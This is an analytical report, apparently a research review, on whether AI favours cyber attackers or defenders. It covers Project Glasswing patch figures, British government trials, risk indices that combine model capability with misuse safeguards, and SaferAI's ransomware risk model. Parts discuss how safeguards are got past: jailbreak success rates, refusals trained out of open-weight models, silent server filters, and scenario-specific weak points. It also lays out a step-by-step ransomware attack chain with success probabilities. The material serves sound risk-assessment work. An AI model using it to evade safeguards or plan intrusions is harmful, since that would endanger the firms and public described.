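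Equifax, the American credit reporting agency, had a patching policy and a security team. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, whose staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. The policy relied on employees to know which software ran on which systems. Attackers got in that May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems.

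Other organisations spend little on security because they don't expect anyone to attack them. Murphy and Stone think this was often reasonable, because there were far more vulnerable organisations than skilled attackers. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and has a 40% chance of success. It is profitable only if a success brings in more than $12,500, which rules out many small firms. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $200, the break-even point falls to $500, and almost any firm becomes worth attacking. For a well-defended target, with a 2% success rate, the break-even point falls from $250,000 to $10,000, but a large company was probably worth attacking even at the higher figure.

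Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators look for clues such as reused code and the hours an attacker works. Fear of arrest would then deter fewer criminals.

#### Why help for defenders arrives later

An attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available, without asking a manager or worrying about damage to the target. Defenders can use the same model, but Murphy and Stone give reasons why most of the benefits will reach trailing-edge organisations slowly:

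- **Writing patches.** AI can help software makers fix flaws faster, but this is rarely what holds up security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, says that vendors fixed 96.9% of those it reported within its deadline of 90 days, or slightly longer in serious cases. Many attacks succeed long after a patch exists.
- **Reviewing code.** AI can catch mistakes before a company releases new software, but most of the software now in use was written years ago.
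- **Keeping an inventory.** An AI tool that tracked every machine might have found Equifax's forgotten application. Someone would have had to connect it to Equifax's unusual mixture of old and new systems first.
- **Watching the network.** Murphy and Stone expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage here, because they control the network and an intruder has to act on it. Constant monitoring by a model could be expensive, however, and every company's network is different.

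They wrote in August 2025, when models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. That obstacle has probably shrunk, since the strongest agents in *CWE-bench* could repair most of the flaws planted in existing software. Better models help less with staff shortages or managers who won't approve updates.

Some trailing-edge organisations will benefit without doing anything, because a cloud provider can update its software for every customer at once. Equipment with built-in software is harder to update. After Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was discovered in 2014, users of industrial controllers and firewalls had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Users whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received an update.

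### What happens when both sides invest more

Murphy and Stone object that discussions of the offence-defence balance usually assume that defenders respond to a growing threat. Their main example is *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), in which Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In their models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, growth in investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

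The cyber model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's makers and users don't. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds $D$. If each side finds flaws at random, and neither can find more than $N$, the attacker's expected number of zero days is

$$A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

because each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of $(N-D)/N$ of being one that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

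| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Extra effort gives the attacker more flaws to use while both sides find only a few, because they mostly find different ones. Once both find nearly all the flaws, the attacker has hardly any left that the defender hasn't also found.

An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same improvement in AI tools favours attackers or that it favours defenders, depending on how many discoveries each side was already making. If better tools raise each side from two discoveries to four, zero days increase by half. If they raise each side from four to eight, zero days fall by a third.

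Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

The reversal depends on the defender being able to cover nearly everything, which isn't always possible. Interceptors fired from ships at incoming missiles sometimes miss. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and stops 80% of them, an average of two missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 20 get through in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to close every path, since they would get in each other's way. Some cyberattacks may work similarly.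 If a company's filters and staff always stop the same share of fraudulent messages, an attacker who sends more messages will succeed more often.

AI could also change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same ones, which helps the defender. New software adds flaws, so defenders can find most of them only if they search faster than programmers make mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expect it to favour defence in the long run if the tools become good enough.

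The model gives a much worse result for a defender who doesn't respond. Suppose two organisations each run their own software with ten flaws, and a better AI model raises the number of flaws attackers find in each system from four to eight. The first organisation uses the same AI model and also goes from finding four flaws to eight, so its zero days fall from 2.4 to 1.6. The second finds one flaw both before and after, so its zero days rise from 3.6 to 7.2.

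### The delay before defences catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round and counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In practice, someone must confirm that the flaw is real, then write and test a patch, and every user has to install it.

AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before the public can. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June.

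Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws with a finished patch.

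Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objects to Anthropic asking the public to trust it without details. The number is low partly because many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also says that disclosing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details for now, but outsiders can't check most of the ten thousand flaws without them.

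How quickly flaws are fixed also depends on who owns the code. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, mostly on their own software, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. They had staff who could change the code without waiting for a volunteer.

How much this matters is easy to see if we add the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time, $f$, to Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula:

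$$\text{usable flaws} = A \times \frac{N - fD}{N}$$

If both sides find all ten flaws and defenders fix 80% of them, the attacker has two left. If defenders fix 14%, the share in Anthropic's open-source figures, the attacker has 8.6 left. When $f$, the share of found flaws that defenders fix, is one half or less, equal increases in effort by both sides never help the defender, however good their searching becomes. The 14% figure is from early in the process and has presumably risen since, but even after a maintainer fixes a flaw, it remains open at every organisation that hasn't installed the patch.

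#### How long a head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose defenders get a six-month head start, spend one month finding and checking a flaw, and wait three more for the software's maker to release a patch. A leading-edge company that installs the patch within two weeks is protected six weeks before attackers get the model. A company that takes five months, about as long as Equifax's old application stayed unpatched, is exposed for three months after they get it.

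The slow company in the example could be exposed for longer, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model by current standards, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the record of changes to the code. If an attacker did this as soon as the patch came out, the company would be exposed for five months instead of three. Early access may make some trailing-edge organisations less safe for a while, because it produces more patches than they can keep up with. Leaving the flaws unfixed would hardly be better, since attackers would eventually find many of them anyway.

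### Trials in the British government

The best public evidence of defenders using frontier models on their own systems, outside the companies that sell the models, comes from two British trials. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI to search their departments' public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. The teams already knew of some, and other protections covered some, but one critical flaw let an outsider run code on a system supporting an important digital service just by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

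The £32 cost is misleading because it leaves out staff time. The models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so the teams built pipelines in which later stages checked the results of earlier ones. The Centre found that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier did comparably well at scanning code. Attackers can use older models too, so if this finding holds elsewhere, exclusive access to the newest model may matter less than Glasswing's results suggest, at least for finding flaws.

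AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives more detail on the human time involved. In AISI's trial on a copy of its research platform, having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up. It produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of these problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time. Letting an agent probe the running system took longer to prepare but gave more reliable results. For under £150, one model found a five-step attack that an ordinary review would probably have missed.

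Both trials show that AI can help a competent team find real weaknesses cheaply. Neither measured whether fewer attacks succeeded afterwards, or compared the results with what the same people could have found in the same time without AI. Both also relied on specialists to check findings and organise repairs, and trailing-edge organisations often don't have such specialists. A school with one IT technician could more easily pay £13,000 than hire the staff to deal with 407 findings.

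### The case that attackers gain more

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that this could change. One reason is that if the best results require a lot of computation, defenders may not be able to afford them across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one. If a company had 2,000 systems and searching each cost £150, it would pay £300,000, and would have to repeat the search as the systems changed. An attacker could pay £150 to search just one.

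The British trials suggest that computation isn't yet the main expense for defenders. Defenders can also share the cost of searching widely used software, because one patch protects everyone who installs it, but each company has to pay to check how its own network is set up. CNAS's argument therefore seems stronger for configuration mistakes than for flaws in common software, and it will become stronger if models keep gaining from larger token budgets.

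CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, and the Hack The Box contests supported this. But mistakes can still expose an attacker if someone is watching. During AISI's trial, a basic commercial alert system missed everything the agent did, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. Unreliability is therefore a much greater handicap when attacking a company with good monitoring than when attacking one without it.

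The remaining argument is that AI able to run an attack from start to finish would free attackers from their shortage of skilled labour. CNAS notes that sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why they played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. CNAS is thinking mainly of military operations, but Murphy and Stone believe the same shortage has protected small firms. Of all the arguments, this one seems the most serious for poorly defended organisations, since many of them have little other protection.

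Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on more than how easily attackers can acquire hacking skill. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that one model may improve the search for flaws while another improves patching or intrusion detection, and the outcome depends on how these abilities interact. CNAS likewise says that decisions about research and deployment can still change the balance. The near-term case that attackers gain more is fairly strong for organisations that patch slowly, but much less clear for well-staffed ones. A trial that tracked actual break-ins at organisations with and without AI tools would be better evidence than either side has now.

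## Capability and safeguards combined: one index or a profile

Someone who misuses a model through its developer's service must get past the developer's safeguards, so an estimate of the danger to the public has to account for both the model's capability and the strength of those safeguards. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combines the two in a single risk index. A research group at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications publishes several scores side by side and argues against adding them up.

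### Concordia's risk index

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The platform gives each model a capability score, based on tests such as capture-the-flag exercises and questions about laboratory protocols, and a safety score, based on measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The risk index combines these two scores, but Concordia's announcement of the platform doesn't give the formula, so it's unclear from the announcement how much a good safety score can offset high capability.

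The simplest index of this kind multiplies capability by the share of misuse that the safeguards let through:

$$\text{index} = \text{capability} \times (1 - \text{safeguards})$$

Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of misuse its safeguards fail to stop. (This formula and the figures that follow are invented.) A model with a capability of 90 out of 100 and safeguards that stop 90% of misuse gets an index of 9, and so does a model with a capability of 30 and safeguards that stop 70%. If someone then finds a way around both sets of safeguards, the first model's index rises to 90 and the second's only to 30, a difference that no one could have predicted from the original index alone.

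According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices could have risen despite better safeguards if capability grew faster than the safeguards improved. Version 2.0 may also measure something slightly different. A reader who sees only the index can't tell which explanation is right.

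The two underlying scores are more informative than a single combined index. In the first edition, from late 2025, models that reason at length scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. This suggests that developers had made their models more capable without strengthening the safeguards to match.

Concordia AI also assesses individual models, sometimes for their developers. DeepSeek commissioned its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that Concordia's fee didn't depend on them. Such terms matter for any evaluation, and particularly for a combined score, because whoever chooses the formula can favour a client without changing any test results.

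### Four numbers for each model

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. The models were released between March 2023 and August 2026 and came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. The researchers used each company's public service, with safeguards active, and reported four numbers for each model.

- Knowledge is an ability estimate from item response theory, based on 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Zero is the average of the twelve models.
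- Resistance is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model holds out against repeated requests for help with misuse, averaged over 298 scenarios. Jin and colleagues call it "defence", but it measures developer safeguards and has nothing to do with outside defences.
- The compliance rate is the share of 200 further questions that the model answers without refusing.
- Severity is a score from 0 to 100 for how usable and dangerous those answers are. It leaves out the questions the model didn't answer.

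The compliance rate and severity should be read together. A model that answers one question in a hundred, very dangerously, would have the same high severity score as one that answers every question just as dangerously. Multiplying the compliance rate by severity gives the average severity per question asked. Jin and colleagues call this product "expected harm", although it is measured in points on their scale and doesn't estimate actual harm.

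Results for seven of the twelve models show how differently the numbers behave:

| Model | Knowledge | Resistance | Compliance rate | Severity | Severity per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 60.2 | 99% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.14 | 89.9 | 86% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
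| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 82% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 88% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.94 | 95.8 | 95.5% | 70.9 | 67.7 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly equal knowledge, but their resistance differs by about 30 points. Claude Opus 4.8 is as resistant as any model in the study, but the answers it does give are the most severe.

The high compliance rates come from fairly ordinary technical questions that could serve good or bad purposes, so they don't mean that the models readily explain how to make weapons. Of the 200 questions, 71 concern chemical safety. In the knowledge test, only 304 questions concern a specific hazard, and the rest cover the general science that a person would need first. When Jin and colleagues counted only those 304, the models' ranking stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93).

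#### Changes over 41 months

Knowledge rose with nearly every release in each family of models. Resistance rose by 31 points in OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5, but by only 13 points in DeepSeek's. Severity didn't fall in any family. It was about three points higher in the latest OpenAI and DeepSeek models than in the earliest, and almost nine points higher in Anthropic's.

The Anthropic comparison starts with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and ends with the much larger Opus 4.8, so some of the increase probably comes from size. Still, developers have mostly reduced how often someone gets an answer, and nothing here suggests that they have made the answers themselves less dangerous.

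#### Cybersecurity

Jin and colleagues also ran a small trial on hacking, with three older models and 16 scenarios. All three models answered at least 98.7% of the knowledge questions correctly and complied with every harm question. Their resistance scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

GPT-4o had the highest average resistance, 61.2, but its scores varied widely between scenarios. It scored 100 in some, including one about stealing data, and 35 in others, including one about injecting malicious scripts into web pages. The average therefore overstates GPT-4o's protection against attackers who know where it is weakest and can choose their technique accordingly.

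### Why the researchers don't add the numbers up

Jin and colleagues' reason for keeping the entries separate is that they have different units, so a sum would be meaningless. Knowledge is on a scale with no natural zero, resistance and severity are points on two different marking schemes, and compliance is a proportion. Danger also rises with knowledge but falls with resistance.

Quantities in different units can still be combined into one score. The researchers multiply a proportion by a severity score, and insurers combine the chance of a fire with the value of a house. Insurers can do this because they know how the two quantities produce a loss. Nobody knows how much an extra point of knowledge adds to the chance of a poisoning, or how many points of resistance would offset that increase, so the weights in an index are guesses.

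They also argue that models can reach the same total in different ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo answers every question but with milder content, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withholds about a tenth of its answers and gives more dangerous answers to the rest. Both score about 69 points per question asked. A developer would fix GPT-3.5-Turbo by teaching it to refuse, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly by making its answers less useful for harm. A government worried about a few skilled attackers, who will ask again after a refusal, should worry more about DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

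Separate scores are easier to justify if they don't all rise and fall together. Across the twelve models, the correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and resistance, 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and 0.326 between resistance and severity. These weak to moderate correlations suggest that the three scores measure different things, but twelve models are too few to show it. The 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be almost nonexistent or very strong. The 30-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence for separate scores, because it far exceeds the uncertainty in the resistance scores, which is under three points either way for models in the middle of the range.

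### What the automated scores can support

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the resistance and severity tests. To check its scores, Jin and colleagues had three specialists score 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing which model had written them. The specialists agreed closely with each other, but GPT-4o-mini's resistance scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs on average, and its severity scores were 18.4 points higher. It therefore rated safeguards as stronger, and answers as more dangerous, than the specialists did.

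Subtracting the averages wouldn't correct this, because the error isn't constant. GPT-4o-mini's typical error in resistance scores was 3.5 points in conversations the specialists judged safe and 46 points in those they judged unsafe.

Errors of this size would badly distort an index that multiplies capability by the share of misuse that safeguards let through. Suppose GPT-4o-mini scores a model's resistance at 95 and specialists would score it at 71. If we read the scores as percentages, that share is 5% using GPT-4o-mini's score and 29% using the specialists', so the automated score would make the index almost six times too low. Jin and colleagues therefore use the automated scores only to rank models.

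The ranking on resistance seems sound. The twelve models' scores span 39 points, and five other language models ranked them almost identically when marking a sample of the same conversations (a correlation of 0.99). The ranking on severity is much less reliable. All twelve scores fall within 8.6 points of each other, and GPT-4o-mini marked models from its own family, OpenAI's, 7.9 points higher than the other markers did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other families. Removing that bias would lower OpenAI's models by five or six points relative to the rest, which is most of the 8.6-point range.

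Part of the severity score covers how far an answer goes beyond publicly available information, which roughly corresponds to capability gain on Anthropic's jailbreak scale. The three specialists read the same answers and agreed least on this part. Two of them gave averages of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, and the third gave 9.8. This disagreement is a little worrying because much of the debate over marginal risk depends on judgements like this one.

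### Choosing between models

People want a ranking, so they will read an index as one even if its makers didn't intend it. The AI Safety Newsletter, for example, called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest current frontier model because it scored lowest on one risk index. A hospital that has to choose a model this month may find that claim more useful than four columns of numbers.

Concordia compares models without weighting capability against safety. It lists the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Any model off the list is less worrying on both counts than at least one model on it. Applying this test to the knowledge and resistance scores in *FUSE*, taken at face value, puts five of the twelve models on the list: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all three DeepSeek models. Adding compliance and severity raises the number to nine. GPT-3.5-Turbo is among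 them, despite knowing far less than the others, because it was the only model that never withheld an answer.

A full profile settles very few comparisons. Someone who has to choose will weigh the columns in their head, and those private weights are harder to criticise than published ones. This is the best argument for an index, but the argument holds only if the formula is public and readers can change the weights.

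Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes a middle course by giving each model separate results that are easy to read. It reports the chance that a single attempt at chemical or biological misuse gets past the safeguards. For chemical misuse, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can use these rates to estimate the risk from repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts probably aren't independent, so the true figures are likely to be lower, but they would still be much higher than the single-attempt rates.

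### When the safeguards don't travel with the model

A model can refuse a request, or the company's servers can block the answer before it reaches the user. If the model's weights leak, only its own refusals remain.

In *FUSE*, the Claude Opus models' rankings depend heavily on how silent responses are scored. In the resistance test, these models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of exchanges, probably because of a filter on Anthropic's side, Jin and colleagues think. Jin and colleagues counted silence as a successful refusal. On the 200 harm questions, Claude Opus 4.8 visibly refused 1% and returned nothing for 17%. When they instead assumed that the model would have answered the silently blocked questions as severely as the rest, its score per question asked rose from 63.9 to 77.2, which moved it from third lowest of the twelve models to highest. Claude Opus 4.5 moved from lowest to around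 the middle, while GPT-5.5, which mostly refuses in visible text, rose only from 64.1 to 66.3.

The second set of figures is close to a worst case, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests without the filter. In conversations where nothing was blocked, Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still scored above 98 for resistance. That is reassuring, although the filter may have let through mainly the easier cases. The older Opus 4 fell from 89.9 to 69.4, so much of its resistance apparently came from the filter.

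With an open-weight model, users can train away the refusals too. A small change to the index can represent this. Let $s$ be the share of misuse attempts that face the safeguards. The remaining attempts get the model's full capability, so the average is

$$\text{index} = \text{capability} \times (1 - s \times \text{safeguards})$$

As an illustration, we can use the percentage of knowledge questions each model answered correctly as its capability, and its resistance divided by 100 as its safeguards. Jin and colleagues would rightly object to this as a measure of risk, since a resistance of 96 doesn't mean that 96% of misuse fails. It does show how the formula behaves:

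| Model | Capability | Safeguards | Index if all attempts face safeguards | Index if half do | Index if none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 0.60 | 31 | 54 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56 | 0.65 | 19 | 37 | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 0.96 | 3 | 43 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 0.96 | 3 | 44 | 84 |

DeepSeek-V3 looks about nine times as dangerous as Kimi K3 with safeguards in place, but Kimi K3 looks slightly more dangerous without them. Both models have public weights, so the comparison without safeguards is more relevant for a determined attacker. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks six times as dangerous as GPT-5.5 with safeguards in place, but GPT-5.5 looks more dangerous once more than about a third of attempts avoid them.

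Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 look equally dangerous in every column, but they shouldn't have the same value of $s$. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5 on its own servers, so an attacker must find a jailbreak that keeps working, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3 and alter it. If 5% of attempts got around GPT-5.5's safeguards and 50% used an altered copy of Kimi K3, the indices would be 7 for GPT-5.5 and 43 for Kimi K3.

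For an open model, $s$ also tends to fall over time, because one person with the necessary skill can remove the refusals and post the result for everyone else to download. The people most intent on harm are the most likely to look for that copy. However, the largest open models need expensive hardware, and many people use them through a company that can add its own filters. Safeguards on an open model therefore still stop some casual misuse, which an index that set $s$ to zero would ignore.

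Closed models, too, can lose their safeguards if someone steals the weights. As *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* points out, companies' safety frameworks treat theft as a separate risk from misuse through their services. An index built only from tests of the public service does not reflect how well a company guards its weights.

Even with a realistic $s$, the index would describe only the help an attacker gets from the model. Neither Concordia's tests nor those in *FUSE* include outside defences.

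How much safeguards should count depends on the decision. A company choosing a model to use through its developer's service can reasonably assume that nearly all its staff will face the safeguards, so an index may serve it well. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should look mainly at the capability score. An index with a fixed formula can't serve both. A profile that lists capability and safeguards separately, along with whether the weights are public, lets each do its own calculation.

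## From test scores to expected harm: SaferAI's cyber risk models

Nobody can convert a risk index of 43 into a number of break-ins or a sum of money, so a government has no obvious way to decide whether 43 is too high. SaferAI, a French non-profit, tries to estimate losses in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. In these models, scores on two hacking benchmarks determine how much AI changes each quantity in the chain from attackers to harm. A companion paper describes the general method.

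SaferAI multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success, but splits the attempts into two factors:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

If AI lets newcomers start attacking, the number of attackers rises. If it lets existing gangs work faster, each gang makes more attempts.

### Nine kinds of attack

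Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept those combinations that seemed realistic and where they expected AI to help. They took the attacker types from a RAND scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur (OC1) | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment |
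| 1–3 people (OC2) | Clinics, law firms, schools | Buying stolen logins, then extortion over stolen data |
| 1–3 people (OC2) | Small and medium firms | Stealing logins by phishing and selling them |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Small and medium firms | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Large companies | Ransomware |
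| Leading state institution (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Cutting off power |
| Leading state institution (OC4) | Major electricity company | Cutting off power |
| Top state unit (OC5) | Weapons manufacturer | Stealing designs with malware that rewrites itself |

SaferAI included pairs of small and large targets to check whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. It left out attacks in which it expected AI to help little, so an average over the nine models would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

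SaferAI divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and copying data out. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would make the attack fail. Each step is given a probability of success if the step before it succeeded, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

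Some tactics cover several techniques, and the risk models distinguish attackers who need all of them to work, attackers who can try each in turn, and attackers who must pick one. With two independent techniques that each work half the time, the first kind of attacker would succeed 25% of the time, the second 75% and the third 50%.

### Ransomware against small firms, without AI

SaferAI publishes its full calculations for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. In the modelled attack, a gang of about ten people rents ransomware from a larger criminal operation, breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data and encrypts its systems. The gang then demands payment for unlocking the systems and for keeping the data private.

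SaferAI bases its estimate of ten such gangs worldwide on about 700 ransomware "affiliates", the criminals who rent the software. It assumes that roughly a third are gangs of this size, that 40% of those attack firms of the relevant size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. Some of these percentages are shares of attacks rather than of gangs. If 29% of attacks begin with a software flaw, far more than 29% of gangs may use one occasionally.

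SaferAI estimates that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The chance of success comes from nine steps:

| Step | What the gang must do | Most likely chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | exploit the flaw in the web application | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | run its own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
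| Discovery | find valuable data and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | reach other computers | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | gather the files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | stay in contact with its malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | encrypt systems and prevent recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely chances multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. SaferAI adds $165,000 for ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is around $550,000. The total, with harm rounded to $0.8 million, is

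$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

The ransom figure is shaky because SaferAI assumed that a survey's average payment of $106,000 was a median and multiplied it by about five to get a mean. If $106,000 was already the mean, the total harm estimate would fall by only about 16%, because recovery costs make up most of it.

A bigger problem is the number of successful attacks. The estimates imply about 13 a year per gang. The police and industry figures that SaferAI collected suggest three to six a year per affiliate, but an affiliate could be one person or a whole gang. The yearly total would be as low as $24 million if an affiliate is a gang, but $280 million if it is one person, because a gang of ten might then succeed 35 times a year. Estimating attempts and success rates separately hides this uncertainty about the number of successful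 attacks, which is better documented than either.

SaferAI checked the result against outside data. If everyone in the business earned as much as these gangs, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The figures are reassuringly close, but the check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the harm in this scenario, and it relies on the same guess about how many affiliates there are.

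Requiring every step to succeed also leaves out some harm. An attack that encrypts a firm's systems but fails to copy the data does serious damage, yet it counts as a failure. Dropping the two steps for collecting and copying data would raise the chance of success from 6.4% to 8.4%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks can partly succeed.

### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

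SaferAI asks experts to estimate how benchmark scores relate to crime, because no data connect the two. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its first attempt, a pilot study. The pilot covered a single step, in which a gang that has already tricked someone at a large American company must create malware and install it. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

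The experts saw five capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. They had 15 minutes per task to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise.

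They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. AI at the higher level would thus add 15 to 40 percentage points. SaferAI had invited twenty people, but only seven answered every question, and it discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The pilot shows that experts can give such estimates, but it gives little reason to trust them.

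#### The larger study

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They followed a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. In each round, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. People with strong forecasting records led the discussion, and the experts didn't have to agree. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 of these estimates. To limit the work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

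The other benchmark is BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI used it for the early steps of the attack and for the numbers of attackers and attempts, and used Cybench for lateral movement, impact and the amount of harm. Murray and colleagues admit that some of these matches are poor. For instance, the experts had to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations from puzzles that include a lot of cryptography.

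Much of the experts' reasoning concerned things a benchmark doesn't measure. Several doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a criminal operation to accept you. LockBit, once the largest of these operations, asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought newcomers could operate alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can find. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI would save gangs a lot of technical work, but some wondered whether gangs would want the attention that more attacks would bring.

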